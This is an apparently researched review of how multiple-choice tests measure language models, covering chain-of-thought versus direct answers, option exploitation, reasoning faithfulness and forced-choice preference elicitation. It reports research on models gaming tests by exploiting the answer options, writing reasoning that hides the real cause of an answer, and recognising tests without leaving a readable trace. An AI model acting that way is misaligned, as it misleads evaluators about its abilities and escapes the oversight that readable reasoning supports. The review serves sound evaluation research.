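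Without reasoning, three of the models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R) did about as well on SuperGPQA when they saw only the options as when they saw the question too. Their scores on the full questions without reasoning are therefore weak evidence that they solved any of them. With reasoning, the gap between the options-only and full-question scores widened noticeably.

Balepur and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, so the scored letter wasn't always the most probable one, and the direct answers in this study were not quite single-token evaluations. If reasoning makes the final letter nearly certain, random sampling lowers accuracy more for direct answers than for reasoned ones, and this difference becomes part of the measured gain.

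### What a 20-point gap contains

Two overall scores don't show which questions a model gained or lost by reasoning. Suppose a tester gives a model the same 100 questions both ways, with these invented results:

| | Right with CoT | Wrong with CoT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right directly | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong directly | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

When the model reasons in writing before it answers, its score rises from 60% to 80%. Its answers change from wrong to right on 25% of the questions and from right to wrong on 5%. Reasoning therefore corrects 62.5% of the model's wrong direct answers and makes 8.3% of its correct ones wrong. The same two scores could also result from gains on 20% of the questions and no losses, in which case the model would still correctly answer every question it got right without reasoning. Or they could result from gains on 40% and losses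 on 20%, in which case a third of its correct direct answers would become wrong.

The paired results also give a more precise estimate of the gap. For *n* questions,

standard error = √(gains + losses − (gains − losses)² / n) / n

Here the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(30 − 4) / 100, or 5.1 points. A tester who treated the scores as coming from different sets of questions would calculate 6.3 points. If reasoning made no difference and a changed result was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would occur about 0.03% of the time.

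Some gains and losses can come from luck rather than reasoning. If the model guesses among four options on 20 questions and guesses again after its chain of thought, on average it will be right only the first time on 3.75 of them (20 × 1/4 × 3/4) and right only the second time on another 3.75. Luck could therefore explain most of the five losses. Running each condition twice shows how many answers change when the instructions stay the same.

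### More than reasoning changes

The 20-point gain may not come from explicit reasoning alone. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three explanations for such gains: the content of the written text, the process in the hidden states, and additional serial computation of any kind. An ordinary comparison of chain-of-thought with direct answers changes all three. Wang considers the hidden states the best default explanation but acknowledges that few studies keep the amount of computation equal.

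Filler tokens add parallel computation, so the filler-token results leave open the role of extra serial steps. But the paper counts these results as support for the third explanation, extra serial computation.

A fairer comparison would also give the direct answers more computing time. Sprague and colleagues suggest combining the answers to several prompts. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, one such method, averaging the model's predictions over rotated orderings of the options, raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy on MMLU by 13 points without any written reasoning.

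The format can produce an even larger false gain. Prefilling the start of the answer more than doubled Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score in Cappelletti and colleagues' tests. A chain of thought lets such a model write its usual opening and then leads it to state a letter. Anyone who compared its chain-of-thought score with its direct score without prefilling would credit reasoning with points that a few prefilled words recover.

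Errors in reading the written answer have the opposite effect. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that scores on MMLU-Pro depend on the program that extracts the final answer from the reasoning text. A general extraction method, not tuned for the benchmark, did better than the rules built into a widely used testing program. In their own tests, Wang and colleagues picked a random option whenever their search patterns found no answer, so a correct but oddly phrased solution usually counted as wrong. This lowers the CoT score but hardly affects the score when the model gives only a letter.

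### Reasoning before or after the options appear

Options can also change the problem the model is solving. Suppose a question asks which positive number satisfies x³ + x = 130, with the options 3, 4, 5 and 6. Solving the equation without the options takes some algebra, but with them a model can try each number and find that 5³ + 5 = 130. A model that answers directly might do these checks in parallel, since none depends on another, but a chain of thought lets it do them one at a time and compare the results.

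Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from the options by varying when they appear. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. The main conditions were these, with single-token evaluation added for comparison:

| What the model sees first | What it does | What follows | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Reasons and writes an answer | Nothing | Yes |
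| Question and options | Reasons and picks an option | Nothing | Yes |
| Options only | Reasons and picks an option | Nothing | Yes |
| Question | Reasons and writes an answer | Sees the options and gives one token | Yes, if reasoning can be off in the second step |
| Question and options | Gives one token without reasoning | Nothing | No |

Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance when models could reason only before they saw the options. When large models could reason after seeing the options, they tended to score far higher on multiple choice than in free text.

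Some of that difference is ordinary guessing, so Raman and colleagues compare the multiple-choice score with what a model would get if it solved the same questions as in free text and guessed on the rest. With *k* options,

excess = multiple-choice accuracy − [free-text accuracy + (1 − free-text accuracy) / k]

A model that solves 60% of the questions in free text would reach 70% by guessing among four options on the rest. If it actually scores 90% when shown the options, its excess over guessing is 20 points. Nearly every model had a positive excess, and reasoning models generally had the largest. Among the reasoning models, size made no clear difference to the excess, partly because nearly all of them scored above 90% when shown the options.

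Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 points from seeing the options first, and that reasoning models gained even more. That can't be true of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 77.3% in free text and so could gain at most 22.7 points. The grading may also widen the gap between free-text and multiple-choice scores. Free-text answers were checked with fixed rules that counted a number as wrong if too many of its digits were incorrect, while on a multiple-choice question the model would get credit for choosing the letter of the nearest option.

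Models sometimes chose the option closest to their own result, but this explains only part of the gain. It happened in about 23% of the questions that a reasoning model got right with the options and wrong without them. To test how much models relied on the correct option being in the list, the researchers replaced it with the equivalent of "none of the above" in one out of every *k* questions, and replaced a wrong option with that phrase in the rest. Accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points for most models. DeepSeek R1 70B recognised only 58% of the cases in which no other option was correct.

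The study doesn't measure how a single-token score relates to free-text ability, because none of its listed conditions shows the question and options and then allows only a letter. However, the appendix prints such a prompt under the name of the condition with reasoning. The prompt most likely belongs to the second step, where a model has already reasoned. If the label were correct, the non-reasoning models would have answered directly in that condition, and their results would need a different interpretation.

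For the one-token step, the software tried ending the prompt with "Answer:" followed by a space and by a line break, and kept whichever gave the correct letter the higher probability. These scores are slightly too high, because a real test can't use the correct letter to choose the prompt.

A correct letter can also follow incorrect reasoning. In *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, Zhang and Nguyen had 21 models explain their answers to GPQA questions, and another language model compared the explanations with a reference. Requiring a sound explanation as well as the right letter lowered the scores by 10 to 26 points. In some cases a model derived a result that matched none of the options and picked the nearest one. The explanation also had to say why the other options were wrong, so the drop overstates how many correct letters followed incorrect reasoning.

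Training may encourage such habits. Guo, Ge and colleagues, in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, warn that a model rewarded for correct letters can learn to guess or eliminate options instead of solving the problem. The 2026 conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of its mistake. If a model chooses 6 for the equation above, someone might conclude that it made an algebra error, when it may not have done any algebra.

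### Did the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model that writes a chain of thought before its final letter may have chosen the letter before it starts writing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt to the answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model arrives at its answer, which requires the route through the reasoning.

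Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested models with solved examples whose answer was always A. If a model follows the pattern, answers A and defends that choice with facts about the subject, its explanation leaves out the real cause. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites this work as evidence that written reasoning is sometimes unfaithful. Newer reasoning models differ in whether they mention such a pattern. On Nowak and colleagues' nonsense questions, GPT-OSS mentioned the pattern in the example answers, but Qwen3-8B benefited from it without mentioning it.

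Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer was already fixed before its written reasoning ended. They took chains of thought, usually three to six sentences long, from a 175-billion-parameter assistant and cut each one off before the first sentence and then after each sentence in turn. At each cut, they prefilled the start of a final answer and compared the probabilities of the option letters. With the whole chain removed, this is a single-token evaluation.

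The researchers also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose the option 4.67%. The paper describes this as picking the closest option, though 7.2% is slightly closer. Either way, the model based its answer on the altered text.

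For both tests, the table gives what the paper calls the area over the curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that differ from the original final answer across all the places where the researchers cut or altered the text. A value of 0.44 means that about 44% of answers differed, on average.

| Task | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT | Cut off | Mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
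| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On OpenBookQA and the two ARC tests, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time. Accuracy can't change by more than the share of answers that change, so the direct score on these tests is within ten points of the score with reasoning and is a good guide to it.

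On AQuA, the chain of thought changed more than 60% of the answers. Without it, the model scored 28%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This direct score is a legitimate measure of what the model does in a single pass, but a poor guide to what it can do once it writes out its steps. Two models could both score 28% directly and differ widely with a chain of thought.

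Accuracy alone can hide this dependence. AQuA's score rose by only 15 points, so most of the changed answers cancelled one another out or replaced one wrong letter with another. LogiQA's score rose by one point, yet its answers depended on the written reasoning more than those of any task except AQuA. A tester who saw only the two LogiQA scores might wrongly conclude that the model usually gives the same letter with and without reasoning.

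If the letter stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, the model didn't need the missing text, but the complete text might still have influenced it. On every task in the table, inserting mistakes into the reasoning changed more answers than cutting it short did. So a model can still follow a wrong step it reads, even if it would have reached the same letter without the rest of its reasoning.

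The truncation test can also use probabilities in place of letters. *LIFT* (2025) measures how much the log probability of the answer drops when a reasoning step and everything after it are missing. If the tester removes the whole chain, the measure becomes

log p(answer | question and reasoning) − log p(answer | question)

Comparing the probability of the final answer before and after the reasoning shows whether the reasoning confirmed the model's choice or changed it. Suppose the final answer is B, with a probability of 90% after the reasoning. If B had 60% before the reasoning, the difference in natural log probability is 0.41 and the letter stays the same. If B had 5%, the difference is 2.89 and the direct answer was almost certainly another letter.

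How much a model relies on its written reasoning depends on both the model and the prompt. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, and suggested that a model may rely more on written reasoning when it can't do the task without writing it out. As models improve, direct scores may therefore become more informative on easy tests, while harder tests still depend on written reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that answers usually settled early in an ordinary chain of thought. When the researchers split the question into smaller questions, mistakes in the reasoning changed the answer much more often.

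Evidence is mixed on whether newer models' written reasoning reflects how they chose their answers. Balepur and colleagues checked the reasoning that models wrote when shown only the options. GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90% of the time, but an explanation invented afterwards would also agree with the answer. The reasoning also mentioned clues that the researchers had planted in the options. This is better evidence, though a model may mention an obvious clue, such as a duplicated option, and leave out a subtler influence.

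Wang's review reports that reasoning models are more likely than other models to mention the hints that influence them, but often don't. It also reports that hidden states can show whether an answer will be correct before the text states it, which allows a program to stop the reasoning early with little or no loss of accuracy. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) examined early stopping on GPQA. Its classification includes cases where the model answered correctly although its reasoning up to that point didn't logically support the answer.

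If a model's answer stops changing 40% of the way through a long chain of reasoning, the model may still have needed that 40%. Early stopping therefore doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary, though it is often taken to. Only testing the model without reasoning shows whether it had settled on the answer from the prompt.

### When written reasoning lowers the score

A chain of thought reduced accuracy on only one of Lanham and colleagues' eight tasks, HellaSwag, where the loss was 4.7 points. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B lost 3.9 points, Gemma-7B lost 3.6 and GPT-4-Turbo lost 0.2. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the first two losses are well beyond sampling error, but GPT-4-Turbo's is still too small to mean much.

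Wang and colleagues attribute the MMLU results to the questions, most of which test knowledge and require little reasoning. That explains why a chain of thought adds nothing, but not why it would lower scores. A weaker model may write a false statement and then base its answer on it, as in the experiment with inserted mistakes. The extraction program also has more chances to fail on a longer response. The larger assistant in Lanham and colleagues' study gained 3.8 points on MMLU, so a chain of thought doesn't lower every model's score on knowledge questions.

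HellaSwag may be a special case, because the style of its endings gives away many correct answers. A model might rely on that style when it answers directly, but judge the events in the passage when it reasons in writing. If so, the lower score with written reasoning could come from a more sensible way of answering. None of these studies tested this explanation, but a tester could do so by rewriting all the endings in the same style.

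Losses aren't limited to older models. Li and colleagues' tests of position bias found that DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was lower in its reasoning mode.

### Forcing a reasoning model to answer at once

A bare letter may be an unusual response for a reasoning model. If such a model scores low without written reasoning, it may be unable to compute the answer in one pass, or it may compute the answer but fail to output it immediately as a letter.

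Obozov and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro suggest that the second problem can be severe. The best attention head in Qwen3-14B was almost 30 points more accurate than the letter the model gave directly. The gap was less than five points in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has no reasoning training. An unfamiliar format could explain the larger gap in Qwen3-14B, but the two models differ in much more than their reasoning training.

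The way the tester prevents reasoning matters too. Qwen3 has a built-in switch to turn reasoning off, so its developer presumably trained it to give at least some answers without a chain of thought. If a model has no such switch, a tester with access to its weights can prefill an empty reasoning section. The model's training may never have included an empty reasoning section, which makes a low score harder to interpret.

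Comparing easy and hard questions can help separate the two explanations. In this invented example, the one-step questions each require a single fact, and the two-step questions require combining those same facts.

| | One-step questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, direct | 95% | 40% |
| Model 1, CoT | 97% | 90% |
| Model 2, direct | 45% | 40% |
| Model 2, CoT | 97% | 90% |

Model 1 can answer with a letter when it only has to recall a fact, so its low score on the two-step questions probably reflects a limit on latent reasoning. Model 2 fails even on facts it clearly knows, so its 40% on the two-step questions is almost no evidence about its latent reasoning, because the format alone could account for the errors. Wiegreffe and colleagues' colour questions, which contain their own answers, are an even simpler control, provided the tester uses the same prompt and reasoning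 setting.

If a model fails the easy questions, the tester can try to make the format more familiar. Showing the model solved examples that end in a bare letter may be enough. With an open model, the tester can also fine-tune briefly on direct answers to easy questions from other subjects, then repeat the hard test. A large improvement would suggest that the first score understated what the model could already work out in one pass, because the training did not include the facts or combinations the hard questions require. If the model now passes the easy questions but its score on the hard test barely changes, a limit on latent reasoning becomes the more likely explanation.

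## What does a forced letter say about a model's beliefs, values and self-knowledge?

Testers also give models multiple-choice questions that have no correct answer. A prompt might ask whether a model would rather write a poem (A) or sort a list of names (B), and the tester compares the probabilities of the two letters. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems have the goals their developers intended, use such questions to look for preferences that a model might not show in a longer answer.

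### Why researchers ask for an immediate letter

One reason to ask for a single letter is that it takes little computation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) has models choose between financial portfolios by producing a single token. With an open model, one forward pass gives the probability of each choice. With a commercial model that returns only its answer, the tester has to estimate those probabilities by repeating the question, and even 40 repetitions leave a standard error of about eight percentage points if the model is evenly split.

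The probabilities also indicate how strong a preference is, since 95% for the poem suggests a much stronger preference than 55%. A model that must answer immediately with a letter can't write a justification or reason in text about which answer the tester wants to see.

Perez and colleagues (2022) made such tests common with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write 154 datasets of questions on topics such as political views, flattery and the desire for power. In each question, one answer is labelled as matching the behaviour under test, and human raters agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. Larger models more often repeated a user's stated view and expressed a desire to acquire resources and keep their goals. These results show which answers models choose when asked, not whether a model that says it wants more computing power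 would try to get it.

### Fitting one scale to many choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers usually sampled ten answers to each prompt and showed every pair in both orders.

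They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. In their model the utility varies randomly around a mean μ with a variance σ², and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 to 50% and 1 to 84%. If the poem has a mean of 1 and sorting a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the poem 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the means and variances to some of the choices and tested them on the rest.

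As models became more capable, the fit improved and their choices within triples of outcomes became more consistent. A model's choices form a cycle if it prefers x to y and y to z but z to x. Random choices produce a cycle in 25% of triples, while the largest models produced one in under 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems, some of them disturbing, have emerged in these models. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

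### What the inference assumes

To get from "the model gives A a probability of 95%" to "the model prefers the poem" in a sense that matters for safety, a researcher has to assume four things:

1. The letter depends on the content of the option, not on its label or place.
2. The model has a preference to report, and the forced choice doesn't create one.
3. Without written reasoning, the model can't give an answer that merely suits the tester.
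4. The same preference affects the model's other choices and its actions.

The letter and its probability can look exactly the same whether or not these assumptions hold, so each needs its own test.

### A lean towards A looks like an opinion

On a knowledge test, a model that favours A scores noticeably lower when the correct answer has another letter. An opinion question has no correct answer, so the same preference looks like an opinion. The only way to detect it is to swap the options. In this invented example, the poem is A in the original order and B in the swapped order.

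| Model | Picks A, original order | Picks A, swapped order | Picks the poem, original → swapped | Picks the poem, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% → 30% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 30% | 70% → 70% | 70% |
| Model 3 | 90% | 60% | 90% → 40% | 65% |

In the original order, Models 1 and 2 give identical results. The swap shows that Model 1 has no preference between the tasks and just picks A 70% of the time, while Model 2 prefers the poem regardless of its letter. Model 3 has both a preference and a lean. PriDe's formula separates them when there are only two options. Let *l* be the log odds of A, ln(p / (1 − p)), in each order:

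lean towards A = (l in original order + l in swapped order) / 2

preference for the poem = (l in original order − l in swapped order) / 2

For Model 3, the log odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so its preference for the poem is 0.90. This converts back to 71%, slightly more than the simple average of 65%. For Model 1, the preference is exactly zero.

Averaging corrects the estimate for Model 1 but hides why it is 50%. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean and collected 20 answers with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times. It therefore chose each side 20 times, and its average was 50%, the same as for a model that judged the two sides equal.

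Researchers often summarise such answers with an index of how decided a model is:

index = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |share of answers for one side − 0.5|

The index is 1 if the model always picks the same side of each dilemma and 0 if it always splits evenly. Won and colleagues also counted the dilemmas on which a model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders. They retested the three models with the lowest index, using other connections to each model.

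| Model | Index: standard client → plain API → reasoning on | Same letter in both orders: standard client → plain API → reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 → 0.66 → 0.64 | 61% → 39% → 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 → 0.79 → 0.67 | 50% → 28% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 → no result → 0.63 | 100% → no result → 22% |

With 20 answers in each order, a model that chose at random would pick the same letter most often in both orders on about 34% of dilemmas. Chance could explain Sonnet's 50% but not DeepSeek's 100%. For the two Claude models, the index rose when the researchers switched from the subscription client to the plain API, with reasoning off both times. So a model can look neutral or decided on the same dilemmas depending on the software around it.

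Mazeika and colleagues argue instead that models use a fixed letter to express indifference when the prompt gives them no other way to do so. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A in both orders of the options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. The researchers support their interpretation by reporting that utilities predict new choices much better if they average over both orders. But averaging removes a letter preference whatever its cause, so it would improve the fit even if the preference didn't express indifference. Won and colleagues' results also count against the idea that a fixed letter always means indifference, since the same dilemmas produced clear choices under other conditions. However, reasoning or a different system prompt could have created those preferences, and Won and colleagues don't claim that the later answers are the model's true values.

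### What happens when models don't have to choose

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined a popular political questionnaire with 62 propositions. It allows four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had used prompts meant to make models pick an answer. Without such prompts, four of the ten models they tested gave no valid answers, and even the most compliant model gave valid answers to only 76% of the propositions. In 95 of 100 sampled invalid responses, the model stressed that it couldn't have an opinion.

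The researchers then tested Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 on small changes in wording, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. Each model's overall position on the political map moved farther than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions.

Röttger and colleagues asked models for a blog post or opinion piece instead of a label. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any. The paper reports that the changes moved both models towards more right-leaning and libertarian positions. But since every change went the same way, a general tendency to agree with statements in the multiple-choice format, or to disagree in essays, could explain much of the shift. Such a tendency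 can be mistaken for a political view, as can a lean towards A. A tester can check for it by pairing each proposition with its negation. The writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so the results don't show what the models would write without that instruction.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in five larger models. On 180 questions from international opinion surveys, reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of the full option often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

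They also re-examined GPT-4o's apparent ranking of human lives. They asked it to compare saving lives in every pair of 11 countries, using a four-point scale and a five-point scale that added "No preference" in the middle. On the four-point scale, it favoured some countries over others, but on the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They conclude that the ranking comes from the forced choice and isn't a stable preference.

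That result shows that the ranking depends on the format, but not which format is more informative. Developers train assistants to treat people equally, so one would expect a model to answer "No preference" whether or not anything else in it favours some countries. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. They instead use the pattern across many choices as evidence, arguing that arbitrary answers wouldn't produce it.

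### Does consistency show that a preference is real?

Consistent choices show that a model is following some rule rather than answering at random, but the rule may have nothing to do with the value of lives. Suppose a model is indifferent between countries and breaks every tie by choosing the one that comes first in the alphabet. Its choices would contain no cycles, and a scale fitted to them would predict new choices perfectly.

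The exchange rates need extra caution because of how Mazeika and colleagues calculate them. For each country, they fit a curve to the utility of saving N lives:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between their lives is e raised to the power of (difference in *b*) / *a*. In an invented example, if *a* is 0.1, the difference in *b* is 0.23, and every utility has a variance of 1, the exchange rate is e^2.3, or about ten to one. But when the numbers of lives are equal, the model would choose the favoured country only 56% of the time. A ten-to-one rate can come from a strong preference between countries, or from a slight preference in a model that hardly responds to the number of lives.

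Mazeika and colleagues checked how far GPT-4o's and GPT-4o mini's utilities depend on the prompt. The utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different wordings and different labels, and also when the question followed a long software log. This is much better evidence than a test with one order and one wording. It is compatible with Röttger and colleagues' results because the outcomes range from saving a child from a terminal illness to receiving a parrot. A model that ranks very different outcomes the same way each time will have a high correlation even if its choices between many close pairs change.

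*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether a single scale can describe a model's preferences. If each outcome has one score and the same amount of random noise, a model that chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. The paper measures how far the real figure falls below this minimum, so 55% would be a shortfall of 25 points. The shortfalls follow a pattern, and neither the order of the options nor the prompt explains them. The paper therefore proposes that models use several rankings rather than one ranking with noise. Mazeika and colleagues' utility model can account for some of these shortfalls because it lets the noise differ between outcomes. But if a language model ranks outcomes by cost in one comparison and by fairness in another, no single utility describes what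 it values.

### An immediate answer can still be a trained answer

A direct answer is not necessarily more honest, because a model can adjust its answer to its audience without written reasoning. Giving an approved answer to a familiar kind of question takes very few steps, and training to follow instructions changes the same weights that compute the first token. Llama2-7b-Chat, for example, refused the "moral scenarios" questions without reasoning in writing first. Asking for a single letter prevents a model from writing out a plan to please the tester, but its answer may still reflect a learned tendency to give approved answers.

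It can also be unclear whose preference the letter expresses, since a prompt can give a model a different character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between tasks, then trained linear probes to predict these utilities from the models' hidden states. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

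The researchers then shifted Gemma's hidden states along the direction that the probe reads, up for one task and down for the other. Depending on which task they raised, the model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time. Shifts of the same size in a random direction had no effect. This is strong evidence that the choice depends on an internal evaluation of the tasks and not only on labels.

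Gemma's probe scores were higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones when it acted as an ordinary assistant, and higher for harmful tasks when a prompt made it play an evil character. All the characters shared some internal machinery, but Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single underlying set of preferences. So a letter can reflect a real internal preference that belongs to the assistant character and disappears under another prompt.

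### Questions about the model itself

Many questions about a model have correct answers, which makes a lean towards one letter easier to detect. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions. They test, among other things, whether a model can recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour and tell an internal test from real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

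A model's direct and reasoned answers to questions about itself measure different abilities. For example, if a question asks what the second word of the model's reply to some other prompt would be, a model using a chain of thought can write out the reply and read off the word, but otherwise it has to work out the word internally. The difference also matters for safety. If a model can recognise a test only by reasoning in writing, a developer may be able to read that reasoning, whereas a model that recognises tests in a single forward pass may leave no such trace.

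A model may answer a question about itself correctly because its training text describes it, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model has special access to its own workings. *Looking Inward* (2024) tests for such access by training models to predict properties of their own hypothetical responses, then comparing them with other models trained on the same data. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. If the training data were the only source of these predictions, the other models should have done as well. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

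In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making risky financial choices or writing insecure code, without including any description of it. The models could then describe the habit, and one trained on insecure code stated that its code was insecure. When the model answers with a letter, though, training may simply have made one letter or every risk-related word more likely. To help rule that out, a tester could compare the model with one trained on cautious choices in the same format, and present the options in both orders.

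### Moral questions with and without reasoning

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning mode off or at a minimum, and then on. The answers were short structured texts, not single letters, but they began with the verdict, so models with reasoning off gave it before any explanation. The majority verdict over three runs changed in these shares of the scenarios:

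| Model | Verdict changed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

Some of these changes are probably noise, since runs with the same setting disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The direct verdict is therefore a good guide to the reasoned one on most of these scenarios, though Claude's 33 tokens are too few to be much of a test of long deliberation.

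The models disagreed on 21 scenarios when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the average number of model pairs that agreed on those scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur cautiously suggests that reasoning narrows disagreement, but he selected these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so some increase would be likely on any second run. Agreement across all 100 scenarios hardly changed.

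Reasoning has a larger effect in other settings. Khan and colleagues had models compare job applicants' cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies cases where pressure leads a model to choose an option that conflicts with its own moral judgement. Before a forced answer, the model wrote up to 512 tokens, either reasoning about what was at stake or restating the situation in detail without judging it. In both models that had this conflict, moral reasoning moved the choice further towards the model's own judgement than restatement did, and in OLMo-3 the probability of the wrong option was 32 points lower. Because the token limit was the same in both conditions, extra computing time is unlikely to explain the difference.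 Just naming the moral rule produced about a third of the effect in OLMo-3.

The reasoned answer agrees with what the model judges to be right, but researchers learn that judgement by asking the model another question. Agreement between these two answers does not show that either is more fundamental, so it is not enough to establish the reasoned answer as the model's own. The direct answer can also serve as a measure of what the model favours, since the model gives it before its written words can influence it, though it may be more exposed to letter bias. If the direct and reasoned answers differ, the model chooses one option at once and another after reasoning. Calling either one its real view would need further evidence, such as which answer matches its behaviour.

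### Does the letter predict what the model does?

Mazeika and colleagues compared forced choices with free-text answers to questions such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preference also appears in free-text answers, but the model is still only stating a choice.

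Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models do the tasks they picked. Models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. The researchers estimated each model's position bias separately and removed it. *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same kind of choice, presenting each pair in both orders, but reads the model's choice from the first-token probabilities of A and B.

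Wang and colleagues found a link between these choices and open-ended behaviour. They let models write on any topic, then had a language model create questions that would call for similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all the other types. But the other questions came from Quora users, and the models also preferred well-written questions in general, so part of the preference may be for the wording.

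In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of new forced choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who didn't see the outcome compared entries written for a highly ranked outcome with entries written for a low-ranked one.

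| What differed between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to, and a harmful outcome made their work worse, so the test could detect differences in quality. The 95% interval for the preferred outcomes is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any effect is probably small. However, a model may not treat its work as able to bring about an outcome promised in a prompt, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks with visible consequences. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and what they refused, but had mixed or no effects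 on task performance.

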